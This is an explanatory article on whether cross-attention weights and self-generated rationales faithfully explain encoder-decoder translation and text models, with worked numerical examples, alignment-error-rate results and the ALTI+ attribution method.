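# Cross-attention and self-explanation as explanations of encoder-decoder language models

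## Encoder-decoder models, cross-attention and self-explanation

An encoder-decoder language model uses two neural networks to turn one piece of text into another. The encoder reads the whole input and produces a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers), one for each input position. The decoder then generates the output one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. The classic use is translation, where an English sentence goes into the encoder and a Spanish one comes out of the decoder. Most such models today are Transformers, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Google's T5 is a well-known family of them.

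Someone who wants to know why an encoder-decoder model produced a particular output can look at its cross-attention weights, which measure how much of each encoder vector the decoder takes in at each step. They can also use self-explanation, in which the model generates a justification along with its answer. Both are easy to obtain and read. It is still an open question whether either explains how the model encoded its input or why it generated that output.

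### From an input sentence to an output sentence

The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates the process with the sentence "The green witch arrived", which becomes "Llegó la bruja verde" in Spanish. The verb moves to the front and the adjective moves behind its noun, so substituting word by word would produce the wrong order. Real systems split rare words into smaller pieces, but here each word can count as one token.

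The encoder turns the four English words into four vectors, h1 to h4, over several layers. In a step called self-attention, each position in a layer takes in a weighted mix of all the positions in the layer below, both earlier and later in the sentence. By the last layer, the vector at the position of "witch" therefore also carries information about "green" and "arrived", an effect known as context mixing.

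The decoder starts from a start-of-output marker. At each step, it uses the four encoder vectors and the target prefix, which is the output it has written so far, to compute a probability for each token in its vocabulary. The vocabulary often has between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens. In the simplest procedure, the decoder picks the most probable token, adds it to the prefix and repeats.

| Step | Target prefix | Next token |
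|---|---|---|
| 1 | (start marker) | Llegó |
| 2 | Llegó | la |
| 3 | Llegó la | bruja |
| 4 | Llegó la bruja | verde |
| 5 | Llegó la bruja verde | (end marker) |

The probability of the whole translation is the product of the probabilities at the five steps. Training uses many pairs of sentences and, at each position, penalizes the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct next token. The penalty has no term for the attention weights, so any match between them and a human idea of which words correspond is a by-product of learning to predict tokens.

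This process uses attention in three places, which *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes by the dependency each one handles. Encoder self-attention relates input positions to each other, decoder self-attention relates output positions to each other, and cross-attention relates the output to the input. A picture of the cross-attention weights doesn't show either kind of self-attention.

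### How cross-attention works

Cross-attention lets the decoder take a weighted mix of the encoder's vectors. The formula is

softmax(QKᵀ/√d_k)V

where Q, K and V are matrices of vectors called queries, keys and values. The queries come from the decoder: the model multiplies the output of the previous decoder layer by a learned matrix W_Q. The keys and values come from the encoder, whose final vectors the model multiplies by two other learned matrices, W_K and W_V. The number d_k is the length of each query and key.

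For a single output position, the model takes the dot product of one query with the key at each input position. It divides each resulting score by √d_k, where d_k is the number of components in a key, to keep the scores in a workable range. If the components of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d_k, so vectors with more components tend to produce scores of larger magnitude. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that very large scores push the softmax function into a region where training barely changes the model's weights.

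Softmax then turns the scores into positive attention weights that sum to one. For example, if three input positions have scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0, softmax raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, which gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and divides each result by their total, 11.11. The weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The attention output is then 0.67 times the first value vector plus 0.24 times the second plus 0.09 times the third.

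This arithmetic limits what a weight can mean. Only the differences between scores matter, so scores of 102, 101 and 100 would give the same weights. Because the weights must sum to one, they are distributed across the input positions even at a step where no position is of much use. A position with a large weight may also contribute little to the mix. If, for simplicity, the values are the single numbers 1, 1 and 20, the three positions contribute 0.67, 0.24 and 1.80, and the one with the smallest weight contributes the most.

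### Many attention maps

A Transformer runs this calculation many times for each output token. Within one layer, several attention computations called heads run in parallel, each with its own learned matrices. The model joins their results and passes them through one more matrix. In the base model of Vaswani and colleagues, each layer has eight heads, with queries and keys of length 64. They used several heads because a single head averages together input positions that matter for different reasons, while separate heads can pick up different kinds of information from different positions.

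The decoder in that model has six layers, each with its own cross-attention, so it computes 48 sets of weights for every output token. For the witch sentence, with four input positions and five decoding steps, that comes to 960 cross-attention weights.

These maps can disagree. At the step that produces "bruja", one head might put nearly all its weight on "witch" while another spreads its weight evenly or focuses on "The". A single map reflects a choice of layer and head, or an average over some of them, and a different choice could lead to a different explanation. Vaswani and colleagues thought that attention might make models more interpretable as a side benefit. They also observed that individual heads clearly learn to do different jobs, which is part of why the maps are hard to summarize.

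### Where encoder-decoder models are in use

Most large language models behind today's chatbots are decoder-only, meaning that a single network handles both the prompt and the reply. *From Tokens To Agents*, a 2026 guide to language models, reports that this design has largely replaced the encoder-decoder for general-purpose tasks. It says encoder-decoders can still do better on structured transformations, where input and output are clearly separate.

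The evidence on translation is mixed. In a January 2026 draft of their textbook, Jurafsky and Martin call the encoder-decoder Transformer the standard architecture for machine translation and name speech recognition as another task for it. But Koehn (2025), in *20 Years of WMT*, a talk on the history of a long-running translation contest, says that essentially all submissions are now large language models. The textbook is probably a better guide to how dedicated translation systems work than to what research teams now enter in competitions.

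The older encoder-decoder design is still used partly because it takes less computing power to run. Zhang and colleagues trained encoder-decoder and decoder-only models with about 150 million to 8 billion parameters. The decoder-only models used computing power more efficiently in the first phase of training. After further training to follow instructions, the encoder-decoders performed about as well and needed considerably less computing power to run.

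Google has also built encoder-decoders from existing decoder-only models. *Encoder-Decoder Gemma* (Zhang, Moiseev and colleagues, 2025) adapts the Gemma 2 models and keeps cross-attention as a separate step. The smaller model, with 2 billion parameters each in the encoder and decoder, scored about 7 points higher than the original decoder-only model on a set of benchmarks after instruction tuning. Its decoder has 26 layers of 8 heads each, which gives 208 cross-attention maps per output token. The version with 9 billion parameters each in the encoder and decoder has 672.

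The next generation makes the cross-attention maps harder to isolate. *T5Gemma 2* (Zhang, Suganthan and colleagues, 2025) merged the decoder's self-attention and cross-attention into one module, which saved 6.5% of the parameters but lowered average performance by roughly 0.3 points. A single softmax covers the input and the target prefix together. If the toy example above also had one prefix token with a score of 3, that token would take 0.64 of the weight and the three input positions would get 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. An analyst can rescale those three numbers to recover the original shares, but the total that goes to the input now varies from step to step. Methods that assume a separate cross-attention distribution need adjusting before they apply to this model. *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models* (2026), which tests how well models turn structured facts into text, already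 includes T5Gemma 2 as one of its two encoder-decoders, alongside T5.

### Self-explanation

A self-explanation, or free-text rationale, is text that a model generates to justify its own output. In *WT5?!*, Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020) trained T5 to produce self-explanations. In their running example, the input is the instruction "explain sentiment:" followed by a short movie review that ends "we both thought the acting was terrible!" The output is "negative explanation: the acting was terrible".

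The decoder first generates the label "negative", which becomes part of the target prefix, and then generates the explanation in the same way as any other text. The wording of the explanation can therefore depend on the label, but not the reverse, because in this format the label comes first. The two could still share a cause in the earlier computation, and experiments are needed to find out whether they do.

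The explanations in the training data came from people, who wrote them or marked the relevant passages in the input. A model trained on such data learns to produce the kind of explanation a person would give for an answer. This makes the explanations easier to read, but a person's reasons for calling a review negative may differ from what caused the model's prediction.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

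*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two qualities of explanations that people often confuse. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, while faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what caused the model's output.

The movie review shows how an explanation can seem reasonable to readers but be wrong about the model. Suppose that bad reviews in the training data happened to contain far more exclamation marks than good ones, and that the model learned to rely on this. Given the review above, it would still answer "negative explanation: the acting was terrible". But changing "terrible" to "wonderful" would leave the label as it was, while deleting the exclamation mark would flip it.

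Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system whose explanations help users but are unfaithful. It highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, but the highlighted text played no part in producing the answers. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that neither human ratings nor users' success at a task can measure faithfulness. They also warn against treating faithfulness as all-or-nothing, since any explanation simplifies the model and will be inaccurate for some inputs. Researchers need to know whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given model, task or type of input.

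A common way to test faithfulness is erasure, which means removing the part of the input that the explanation cites and seeing whether the prediction changes. Suppose the model with the exclamation-mark habit gives "negative" a probability of 0.95. Removing the words about the acting might lower that to 0.93, while removing the exclamation mark might lower it to 0.30. The small first drop would count against an explanation that cites the acting. Researchers call the size of such a drop comprehensiveness. A companion measure, sufficiency, tests whether the cited part alone is enough to reproduce the prediction.

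Erasure is harder to apply to free-text explanations. Narang and colleagues discuss a sentence in which a city government denies protesters a permit "because they feared violence". A reader knows that "they" means the government because governments sometimes fear violence from protesters. That explanation appears nowhere in the sentence, so there is no passage to delete, and testing such a self-explanation takes a different kind of experiment.

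### What "explain" can mean

In their survey *Towards Transparent AI*, Palikhe, Yu and colleagues (2025) sort explanation methods by the type of model they apply to. They write that the encoder-decoder's two-part design, joined by cross-attention, enables "explainability at both stages", meaning understanding the input and generating the output. In a reworked version from later that year, Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025) repeat the point and describe cross-attention as a way to trace the flow of information between the two parts.

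The design gives an analyst two things to examine, cross-attention weights and self-explanations, but neither records what happened inside the encoder. The decoder computes the weights over finished encoder vectors, and it also writes the self-explanations. The survey's claim is better supported for other methods it covers that do examine the encoder, such as probing, in which researchers train a small classifier to find out what information the vectors contain. Palikhe and colleagues also caution that attention maps become less clear on long or noisy inputs, and they say it is uncertain whether T5's self-explanations reflect causal reasoning or only patterns from training.

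This is difficult partly because "explain" can mean answering at least three different questions. The step that produces "la" in the witch sentence shows clearly how they differ.

Cross-attention weights show which input positions the decoder read, for a given head at a given step. If a head gives 0.8 of its weight to "The", that answer is complete and correct for that head and step, because the weight is the share that the head used. Researchers can compare such weights with word alignments, which link an output word to the input words it corresponds to, and score the match with alignment error rate.

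*Which input influenced the output?* Spanish uses "la" for "the" with singular feminine nouns like "bruja" ("witch"). The English word "The" carries no gender, so information about the witch must have reached the decoder too, either through another head or through the vector at the position of "The", if the encoder had already mixed in information from "witch". A researcher could test the influence of "witch" by changing it to "wizard", which calls for the masculine "el", and measuring how far the probability of "la" falls. Scores for how much each part of the input influenced an output are called attributions, and researchers also compute them from gradients or by breaking the model's calculation into parts. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that a heat map over the input is a claim about relevance to the model's decision. Presenting attention weights as a heat map therefore treats a record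 of what the decoder read as evidence of what influenced it, and the two may differ.

The decoder computes its attention weights before it assigns probabilities to the vocabulary. At this step the weights are the same for "la" as for "el", so on their own they cannot show what led the decoder to favor one over the other.

The sentence a model produces also depends on how the decoder chooses tokens. Jurafsky and Martin give a made-up example in which "yes" is the most probable first word, at 0.5, against 0.4 for "ok". A decoder that always takes the most probable next word produces "yes yes", with a total probability of 0.20, and misses "ok ok", which has 0.28. Translation systems usually reduce this problem with beam search, which keeps several partial outputs at once. Because the same model can give different outputs under different search procedures, a full explanation of why it produced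 one sentence instead of another would have to include the search procedure.

A self-explanation seems to address this last question more directly than weights do, since it gives a reason for the answer in words. In the movie review example, it implies that the model chose "negative" over "positive" because of the acting. Whether that is true depends on how the label would have changed if the review had described the acting differently, and the explanation can't show this.

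## Translation: reading word alignments from cross-attention

Before neural translation, statistical systems learned which words corresponded across large collections of translated sentences, and used these word alignments to build new translations. The 2014 paper that introduced cross-attention presented it as a softer version of word alignment. Translation is a good way to test that interpretation because people can mark the correct alignments by hand and compare them with the attention weights.

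### From soft alignment to heat maps

Early encoder-decoders compressed the whole input sentence into one fixed-length vector, and their translations got worse as sentences got longer. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, instead kept a vector for each input word and computed a new weighted mix of them for each output word. They used recurrent networks, which process a sentence word by word, and their model had one set of attention weights per output word, where a Transformer has dozens. When trained on sentences of up to 50 words, the model with attention scored 26.75 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, compared with 17.82 for the model without it.

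Bahdanau and colleagues called the component that scores each input position an "alignment model". They interpreted each input word's weight as the probability that the output word is a translation of it. In *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning*, Li (2022) counts only three uses of "attention" in Bahdanau and colleagues' paper, against more than twenty of "alignment".

They also plotted the weights for four English–French sentence pairs as heat maps. In one, "European Economic Area" becomes "zone économique européenne", and the strongest weight moves backward through the English phrase as the model generates the French words. In another, "the man" becomes "l'homme", and the weights for "l'" cover both "the" and "man" because the form of the French article depends on the word after it. A traditional alignment would link "l'" only to "the".

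Bahdanau and colleagues presented this as an advantage, which it is for translation. But it also means that even the first heat maps showed something other than word correspondence. The claim that the maps match human intuition was based on maps of four sentences, and Li points out that one of them links "said" to a punctuation mark about as strongly as to its translation, "dit".

Reading attention weights as word alignments still became common. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (Stahlberg, 2019) shows an attention map for "history is a great teacher" and treats the high weight between "is" and the German "ist" as a word relationship that the system learned without being trained to align words.

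Koehn and Knowles (2017) ran a larger check in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*. They ran fast-align, a statistical alignment program, on the input and output of six translation systems and counted how often the input word with the highest attention weight was the one fast-align had aligned with the output word. For five of the systems, attention and fast-align agreed on 72.5% to 78.0% of output words. For German to English, they agreed on 14.9%, because nearly every attention link was off by one position.

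The German–English system translated well despite this, and the English–German system had a normal score of 77.2%. Koehn and Knowles knew of no intuitive explanation, and they had seen equally large mismatches with other training data. They did give reasons to expect some disagreement in any system. To translate a verb, a decoder may also need its subject and object, and each encoder vector already carries information from the whole sentence. *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?* (Ghader and Monz, 2017) similarly found that attention follows alignment closely in some cases and includes context words in others. According to Li's summary of the results, attention matched alignment better for nouns than for verbs, yet the model translated verbs more accurately on average.

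### Alignment error rate

Fast-align makes mistakes of its own, so later studies mostly score attention against links that people have marked. Annotators sort these links into sure ones and possible ones, the second kind being for ambiguous cases. If A is the set of links a system proposes, S the set of sure links, and P the set of possible links (which includes all the sure ones), the alignment error rate is

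AER = 1 − (|A ∩ S| + |A ∩ P|) / (|A| + |S|)

where the vertical bars mean the number of links in a set. A perfect score is 0, and researchers usually multiply the result by 100.

For the earlier pair, "The green witch arrived" and "Llegó la bruja verde", annotators might mark Llegó–arrived, bruja–witch and verde–green as sure and la–The as possible. Suppose a system gets three of these right but links "verde" to "witch". Two of its four links are sure and three are at least possible, so its AER is 1 − (2 + 3)/(4 + 3), or 28.6%.

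Suppose the highest weight for "la" falls on the token marking the end of the input sentence. If the scorer counts this as a wrong link, the AER rises to 1 − 4/7, or 42.9. If the scorer takes it to mean that "la" has no counterpart, the system has proposed only three links and the AER is 1 − 4/6, or 33.3. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) uses the second, more lenient rule. The choice matters because attention falls on the end token very often.

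Scores from different language pairs are hard to compare. Zenkel, Wuebker and DeNero (2019), in *Adding Interpretable Attention to Neural Translation Models Improves Word Alignment*, note that 13,400 of the 17,438 links in a standard English–French test set are labeled only as "possible". They argue that this favors programs that propose few links.

### The word just read and the word about to be written

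In *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences …*, Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021) studied these errors in the most detail. They trained a German-to-English Transformer with six layers and four heads per layer on 1.9 million sentence pairs from Europarl, a corpus of European Parliament proceedings. The test set is 508 sentence pairs that annotators aligned by hand.

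The annotators aligned human translations, which often use different words from those the model would have chosen. Researchers therefore use forced decoding, which means they feed the decoder the human translation one token at a time and record the attention weights at each step. They then average the weights over the heads in a layer and link each English word to the German word with the highest average.

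A set of weights could belong to either of two English words, because at each step the decoder takes in the latest word of the target prefix and predicts the next one. In an example from Kobayashi and colleagues, the decoder has just received "a" and is about to predict "student". Heads in the earlier layers put their weight on "ein" ("a"), while heads in the later layers put it on "Schüler" ("student").

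Using the same architecture and training corpus, Kobayashi and colleagues scored both readings, and Ferrando and Costa-jussà used the results as baselines. When the weights count as links for the word about to be written, the best layer has an AER of 47.7. When they count as links for the word just fed in, the best layer has an AER of 29.8. GIZA++, a statistical aligner from the early 2000s, scores 21.0, and fast-align scores 28.4.

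The 29.8 is less informative about why the decoder chose its next word, even though it looks better for attention. The decoder already has "a" when it computes these weights, and in forced decoding that word is always correct, so finding "ein" in the input only requires matching a known word to its counterpart. Ferrando and Costa-jussà argue that a good score in this setting shows how similar the model can make its representations of the two words. It doesn't show what led the model to "student", so they used the other reading to analyze predictions.

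Even that reading is limited, because the weights are the same for every candidate word, as with "la" and "el". Ding, Xu and Koehn (2019), in *Saliency-driven Word Alignment Interpretation for Neural Machine Translation*, objected to treating weights as alignments for this reason. They used gradients instead, which can give each candidate separate scores. Li reports an AER of 36.4 for their method on a Transformer.

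The two readings also help explain an earlier result. In *Jointly Learning to Align and Translate with Transformer Models*, Garg, Peitz and colleagues (2019) scored each layer of a German–English model on the word about to be written. The first three layers had AERs of 90.0 or more, and the fifth, the best, had 32.6 after the researchers merged alignments from both translation directions. They concluded that the early layers hadn't learned meaningful alignments. But the AER of 29.8 that Kobayashi and colleagues report comes from layer 2, so early layers can align the previous word quite well. This might also explain the off-by-one links in Koehn and Knowles's German–English system, though that system had a different architecture and nobody seems to have confirmed the explanation.

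To read an attention map, one has to know which layer and which reading to use. The figures above are for the best layer, and finding it requires the human alignments. The average AER across all six layers is about 68 under either reading.

### Weight on the end of the sentence

In many of the errors, the highest weight falls on the end token or the final full stop rather than on a wrong German word. Ferrando and Costa-jussà found this for ordinary words, for words with no direct translation and for the later pieces of words that the model splits up. Together these cases make up 60.6% of the errors in the best layer for the word about to be written, and 38.7% for the word just fed in.

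To see what such a weight does, recall that attention multiplies each weight by a value vector and adds up the results. Ferrando and Costa-jussà measured the lengths of the value vectors and found that the one for the end token was almost zero in every head. With invented numbers, a step might look like this:

| Input position | Weight | Length of value vector | Length of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
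| End token | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| "Schüler" | 0.3 | 2.0 | 0.60 |

The end token has more than twice the weight of "Schüler" but contributes about a ninth as much, so a heat map of the weights would make the end token look like the larger contributor.

The weight on the end token still has an effect, because it determines how much the decoder takes from the input overall. If the two weights were swapped, "Schüler" would contribute 1.4 instead of 0.6. If the end token had 0.95, "Schüler" would have 0.05 and contribute only 0.1. Since the weights must sum to one, a head can't lower them all at once, but it can put most of the weight on a token that contributes almost nothing.

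The decoder layer then adds the result to its existing vector for the current position, which was built from the target prefix and anything that lower layers took from the input. When the attention output is close to zero, that vector passes through nearly unchanged, so the prediction gains little from the German sentence at that layer.

Ferrando and Costa-jussà trained the model five times from different random starting points, and in one run the full stop had the near-zero value vector instead of the end token. This suggests that training settles on some convenient token that most sentences contain. It also fits the 2019 experiments in which Zenkel and colleagues blocked all attention to the end token. In the example they plotted, the model's average attention went mainly to the final punctuation mark.

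Kobayashi and colleagues had proposed a general correction the year before. They rewrote the output of a head as a sum over input positions,

y = Σⱼ αⱼ f(xⱼ)

where αⱼ is the weight on position j, xⱼ is the encoder vector there, and f applies the value matrix and the head's share of the layer's output matrix. Their measure of contribution is the length of the whole term, ‖αⱼ f(xⱼ)‖, instead of αⱼ alone. For a layer with several heads, they add up the terms for each input position first and then take the length. This lowered the AER from 47.7 to 41.4 for the word about to be written and from 29.8 to 25.0 for the word just fed in. A repeat with eight heads per layer gave similar gains.

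They could also use the vector lengths to choose a layer without human alignments, at least when aligning the word just fed in. In that case, the layer with the largest average contribution had the lowest AER, 25.0. For the word about to be written, the same rule picked a layer with an AER of 83.0. They left explaining this to future work.

Ferrando and Costa-jussà tried two simpler repairs. The first sets the weights on the end token and the final full stop to zero before picking the highest weight. In the witch example, this would recover the missing link if "The" had the second-highest weight for "la". The second replaces the plain average over heads with a weighted one. A head counts for more if the probability of the output word is more sensitive to that head's value vectors.

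| Method | Word just fed in | Word about to be written |
|---|---|---|
| Average weights | 29.8 | 47.7 |
| Heads weighted | 27.1 | 47.6 |
| Vector lengths (Kobayashi and colleagues) | 25.0 | 41.4 |
| End tokens masked | 23.5 | 39.3 |
| End tokens masked and heads weighted | 22.1 | 38.5 |
| GIZA++ | 21.0 | 21.0 |

Most of the improvement comes from masking the end token. Even at steps where that token gets most of the weight, the small weights that remain still tend to be highest on the right German word. But for the word about to be written, the error rate is still nearly twice that of GIZA++, so the end token accounts for only part of the error. Some of the gap is unavoidable, since GIZA++ uses the finished translation, while the decoder's weights are computed before the word is generated.

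### Whether the weights explain the predictions

Ferrando and Costa-jussà also argue that the alignment errors are informative, because weight on the end token marks the steps where the model relies on its own prefix. They conclude that cross-attention is well suited to explaining translation models.

To support this, they needed a measure of reliance that doesn't use attention. They repeatedly added a small amount of random noise to all the input embeddings, the vectors that represent the German tokens before encoding, while leaving the prefix alone, and computed the variance of the model's probability for the next word. Then they did the same with noise on the prefix. If the probability of "gentlemen" was 0.89, 0.90 and 0.91 with noise on the input, and 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90 with noise on the prefix, the second variance would be a hundred times the first, and the prefix would count as the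 main influence.

They also computed gradients to find which words in the prefix mattered. A prefix word scores high if small changes to its embedding would change the probability of the next word a lot.

One example is a speech that opens by greeting colleagues and ends "Zunächst herzlichen Dank, Herr Burtone, für Ihren Bericht". The human translation has "ladies and gentlemen", followed by "I should like to begin by thanking Mr Burtone for his report". Adding noise to the prefix strongly affected "gentlemen", and the gradients pointed to "ladies". "By" depended mainly on "begin", and "for" on "thanking". The model splits "Burtone" into three pieces. The first depended almost entirely on the German input, while the second also depended on the first. The words that depended on the prefix were also the ones with a lot of attention weight on the end token or full stop.

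This pattern makes sense, and the near-zero value vectors provide a mechanism for it, but all of these comparisons between attention and measured reliance come from one sentence. Across the whole test set, Ferrando and Costa-jussà report how common the end-token errors are, how the encoder vectors for end tokens differ from the rest, and which parts of speech are involved. They don't report how closely end-token weight tracks the noise measure over the 508 pairs.

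The part-of-speech results are indirect evidence on whether grammatical words rely on the prefix and content words on the source, and they are mixed. For each part of speech, Ferrando and Costa-jussà counted how often more than half of a word's attention weight falls on the end token or full stop. This happens for 49.1% of prepositions and similar words and 6.8% of numbers, which fits the idea that words predictable from context need less from the input. But the figure for nouns is 24%, well above determiners at 9.4% and auxiliary verbs at 4.5%. Nouns should be near the bottom if content words relied on the source.

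The noise measure also has limits. It measures how sensitive a word's probability is to small disturbances, so a word the model is almost certain of may score low for both the input and the prefix. It disturbs the whole input at once, so it can support claims about how much the model used the German sentence but not about which German words it used. The scores are also for the words of the human translation. Where that translation has "I should like to begin", the model on its own would have written "first would like to start".

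Separate evidence shows that the balance between input and prefix shifts during a translation. In *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020) measured the two contributions as shares that sum to one. The input's share falls as the translation proceeds and drops sharply at the end-of-sentence token. They attribute the decline to the longer prefix, which leaves the model less uncertain about which input words to use and gives it more to do to keep the output fluent. This makes it more plausible that a model would need some way to reduce the input's influence. A fair test of the end-token idea should also compare words at similar positions, since reliance on the prefix grows along the sentence anyway.

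The evidence supports the claim that a head takes little from the input at steps where it puts most of its weight on a token with a near-zero value vector. Seeing this in a heat map requires the value vectors too, because the weights alone suggest a strong link to a full stop. Cross-attention also has no weights over the prefix, so it can't show that "ladies" was the reason for "gentlemen", as the gradients did. Ferrando and Costa-jussà didn't change the weights to see whether the output changed, a kind of test that is central to the wider dispute over attention as explanation.

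Vector lengths have a similar limitation. They measure how much one layer takes from each of the encoder's output vectors, but the vector at "Schüler" may also hold information from other words in the sentence. Later methods such as ALTI+ try to trace that information back to the input words.

### Training attention to align

Another approach, which predates the Transformer, is to train the attention weights directly to match word alignments. *Character-based Neural Machine Translation* (2015) used links from a statistical aligner to guide attention toward the right words, mainly because attention took a long time to learn and was likely to overfit on small datasets.

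Garg and colleagues applied the idea to a single head in the second-to-last layer of a Transformer. They added a penalty to the usual training loss,

L = L_translation + λ L_alignment

where the second term is large when the head puts little weight on the word that the training alignment links to. They got the best results with λ at 0.05. The training alignments came either from the model's own averaged attention or from GIZA++.

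The model's AER fell from 32.6 to 25.4 with labels from its own attention, to 20.2 when the head could see the whole translation, and to 16.0 with labels from GIZA++, which itself scored 18.9. All of these figures are for alignments merged from both translation directions.

In a larger German–English model, the same training lowered the AER from 66.8 to 17.5 in one direction while BLEU stayed at 33.1, so the model translated equally well whether or not its attention looked like an alignment. In the other direction, an ordinary model's AER was lowest in the fifth pass through the training data, so more training on translation didn't keep improving the alignments.

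The trained head may not explain the translation. Garg and colleagues supervised only one head so that the model would be free to use it or to depend more on the others, and an unchanged BLEU score could occur in either case. Removing the head and checking whether the translations change would be a better test.

Second, the good alignments come from a separate run of the decoder. During translation, the decoder can use only the part of the translation it has already written. It is then run again with the whole translation visible, including the word being aligned, and the alignments are read from the attention weights of that run. Those weights played no part in producing the translation.

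Zenkel and colleagues further separated alignment from translation by freezing a trained translation model and adding an alignment layer on top. This layer has to predict the next word using only a weighted mix of encoder information. Unlike ordinary decoder layers, it can't bypass attention by passing the prefix vector along, so its weights have to fall on useful input words. Its alignment error rate (AER) was 31.5, compared with 66.5 for a plain average of the model's attention.

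They then adjusted the weights for each sentence by gradient descent to make the known output word more probable, which lowered the AER to 26.6. Starting from random weights instead gave an AER of 65.9, and different starting points led to different alignments. This strong dependence on the starting point is a reason not to treat the resulting weights as the model's one true explanation for a word.

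In a follow-up, *End-to-End Neural Word Alignment Outperforms GIZA++*, Zenkel, Wuebker and DeNero (2020) added a preference for linking neighboring words to neighboring words and trained further on the resulting alignments. This reached 16.0 in a single direction, against 18.9 for GIZA++. The alignment layer adds about 700,000 parameters to a translation model with 15 million. Deleting it would leave every output word the same, so its weights can't be a cause of any of them. In *Accurate Word Alignment Induction from Neural Machine Translation*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020) also added a module that beats GIZA++ without influencing translation quality, and they read each word's links at the step where that word is the decoder's input.

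These alignments are still useful. If part of a web page is in bold or contains a link, a translation service needs to know which translated words to format the same way. The alignments only have to be correct for this, and it doesn't matter how the model arrived at its words. Aligners have since moved further from translation. In Li's comparison, a 2021 model that hides words in a finished translation and recovers them from the source and the surrounding text scores 14.4, and a system built on a multilingual language model scores 11.4.

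## Translation: tracing influence through encoder and decoder

Even a corrected cross-attention map assigns weights to encoder vectors that already blend information from many words, and it leaves out the target prefix. *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2022) introduced ALTI+ to address both problems. For each output token, ALTI+ gives every input word and every prefix word a share of the influence, and the shares sum to one.

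ALTI+ extends ALTI, a method for encoder-only models, to encoder-decoder models. It estimates how much each vector in one layer contributes to the next layer, then multiplies these estimates across layers to trace influence back to the words.

### Splitting one layer's output

In a self-attention layer, the new vector at a position is a sum. Every position in the layer below adds a term, and the layer also adds the position's own old vector through a shortcut called the residual connection. A normalization step then rescales the total. ALTI+ rewrites the result as

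x̃ᵢ = Σⱼ Tᵢ(xⱼ) + ε

where x̃ᵢ is the new vector at position i, Tᵢ(xⱼ) is the part that comes from position j, and ε collects the bias terms. The part for position i itself includes the old vector.

Kobayashi and colleagues measured how long each part is. ALTI+ instead measures how close each part comes to the whole vector:

score = max(0, ‖x̃ᵢ‖ − ‖x̃ᵢ − Tᵢ(xⱼ)‖)

Here the bars mean the sum of the absolute values of a vector's components. Dividing each score by the total gives contributions that sum to one.

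Suppose the two-word input "the witch" becomes "la bruja", and vectors have only two components. The new vector at "the" is (3, 1), the sum of (2, 1) from "the" and (1, 0) from "witch". Its length is 3 + 1 = 4. The part from "the" is at a distance of 1 from the new vector, so its score is 4 − 1 = 3. The part from "witch" is at a distance of 3, so its score is 4 − 3 = 1. The contributions are 0.75 for "the" and 0.25 for "witch".

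The parts (4, 1) and (−1, 0) would add up to the same vector, but "witch" would then score 4 − 5, which the formula raises to zero. It would get no share, even though removing its part would change the vector. ALTI+ can therefore miss an input that works against the result.

### Following the shares to the output

Suppose the encoder has two layers with these contributions:

| New vector | From the position of "the" | From the position of "witch" |
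|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, "the" | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Layer 1, "witch" | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Layer 2, "the" | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Layer 2, "witch" | 0.20 | 0.80 |

The inputs to layer 2 are vectors that layer 1 has already mixed. "Witch" can therefore contribute to the final vector at "the" through the position of "the" in layer 1 (0.60 × 0.25 = 0.15) or through its own position (0.40 × 0.80 = 0.32). Its total share is 0.47, which leaves 0.53 for "the". For the final vector at "witch", the same calculation gives 0.31 for "the" and 0.69 for "witch". In a real model, multiplying the layers' contribution tables as matrices adds up all such paths.

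Each decoder layer combines the encoder vectors with a running vector for the current position, which starts out from the prefix. ALTI+ splits the output of cross-attention as before and counts the running vector as one more part. Say that at the step that produces "la", the first decoder layer takes 0.5 from the encoder vector at "the", 0.1 from the one at "witch" and 0.4 from the running vector. The prefix at this step is only the start marker. A map of this layer would favor "the" by five to one, but tracing the shares back to the words gives

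- "the": 0.5 × 0.53 + 0.1 × 0.31 = 0.296
- "witch": 0.5 × 0.47 + 0.1 × 0.69 = 0.304

If the second decoder layer takes 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, half of its output comes from a running vector that already has source information in it. The final shares are

- "the": 0.3 × 0.53 + 0.2 × 0.31 + 0.5 × 0.296 = 0.369
- "witch": 0.3 × 0.47 + 0.2 × 0.69 + 0.5 × 0.304 = 0.431
- start marker: 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2

The source share is 0.8 and the prefix share is 0.2. "Witch" has the most influence on "la", although neither decoder layer took more from the vector at the position of "witch" than from the vector at "the". When the prefix is longer, ALTI+ also splits the decoder's self-attention to divide the running vector's share among the prefix words.

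The multiplication assumes that whatever the next layer takes from a vector has the same proportions as the whole vector, but a real layer may use only some of the information. If layer 2 used only the information about gender, all of which came from "witch", the true share of "witch" would be higher than 0.47. ALTI+ also leaves out the decoder's feed-forward networks, which transform each vector after the attention steps. It stops at the decoder's last vector, before the model computes probabilities, so the shares are the same for "la" as for "el".

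### Shares in trained translation models

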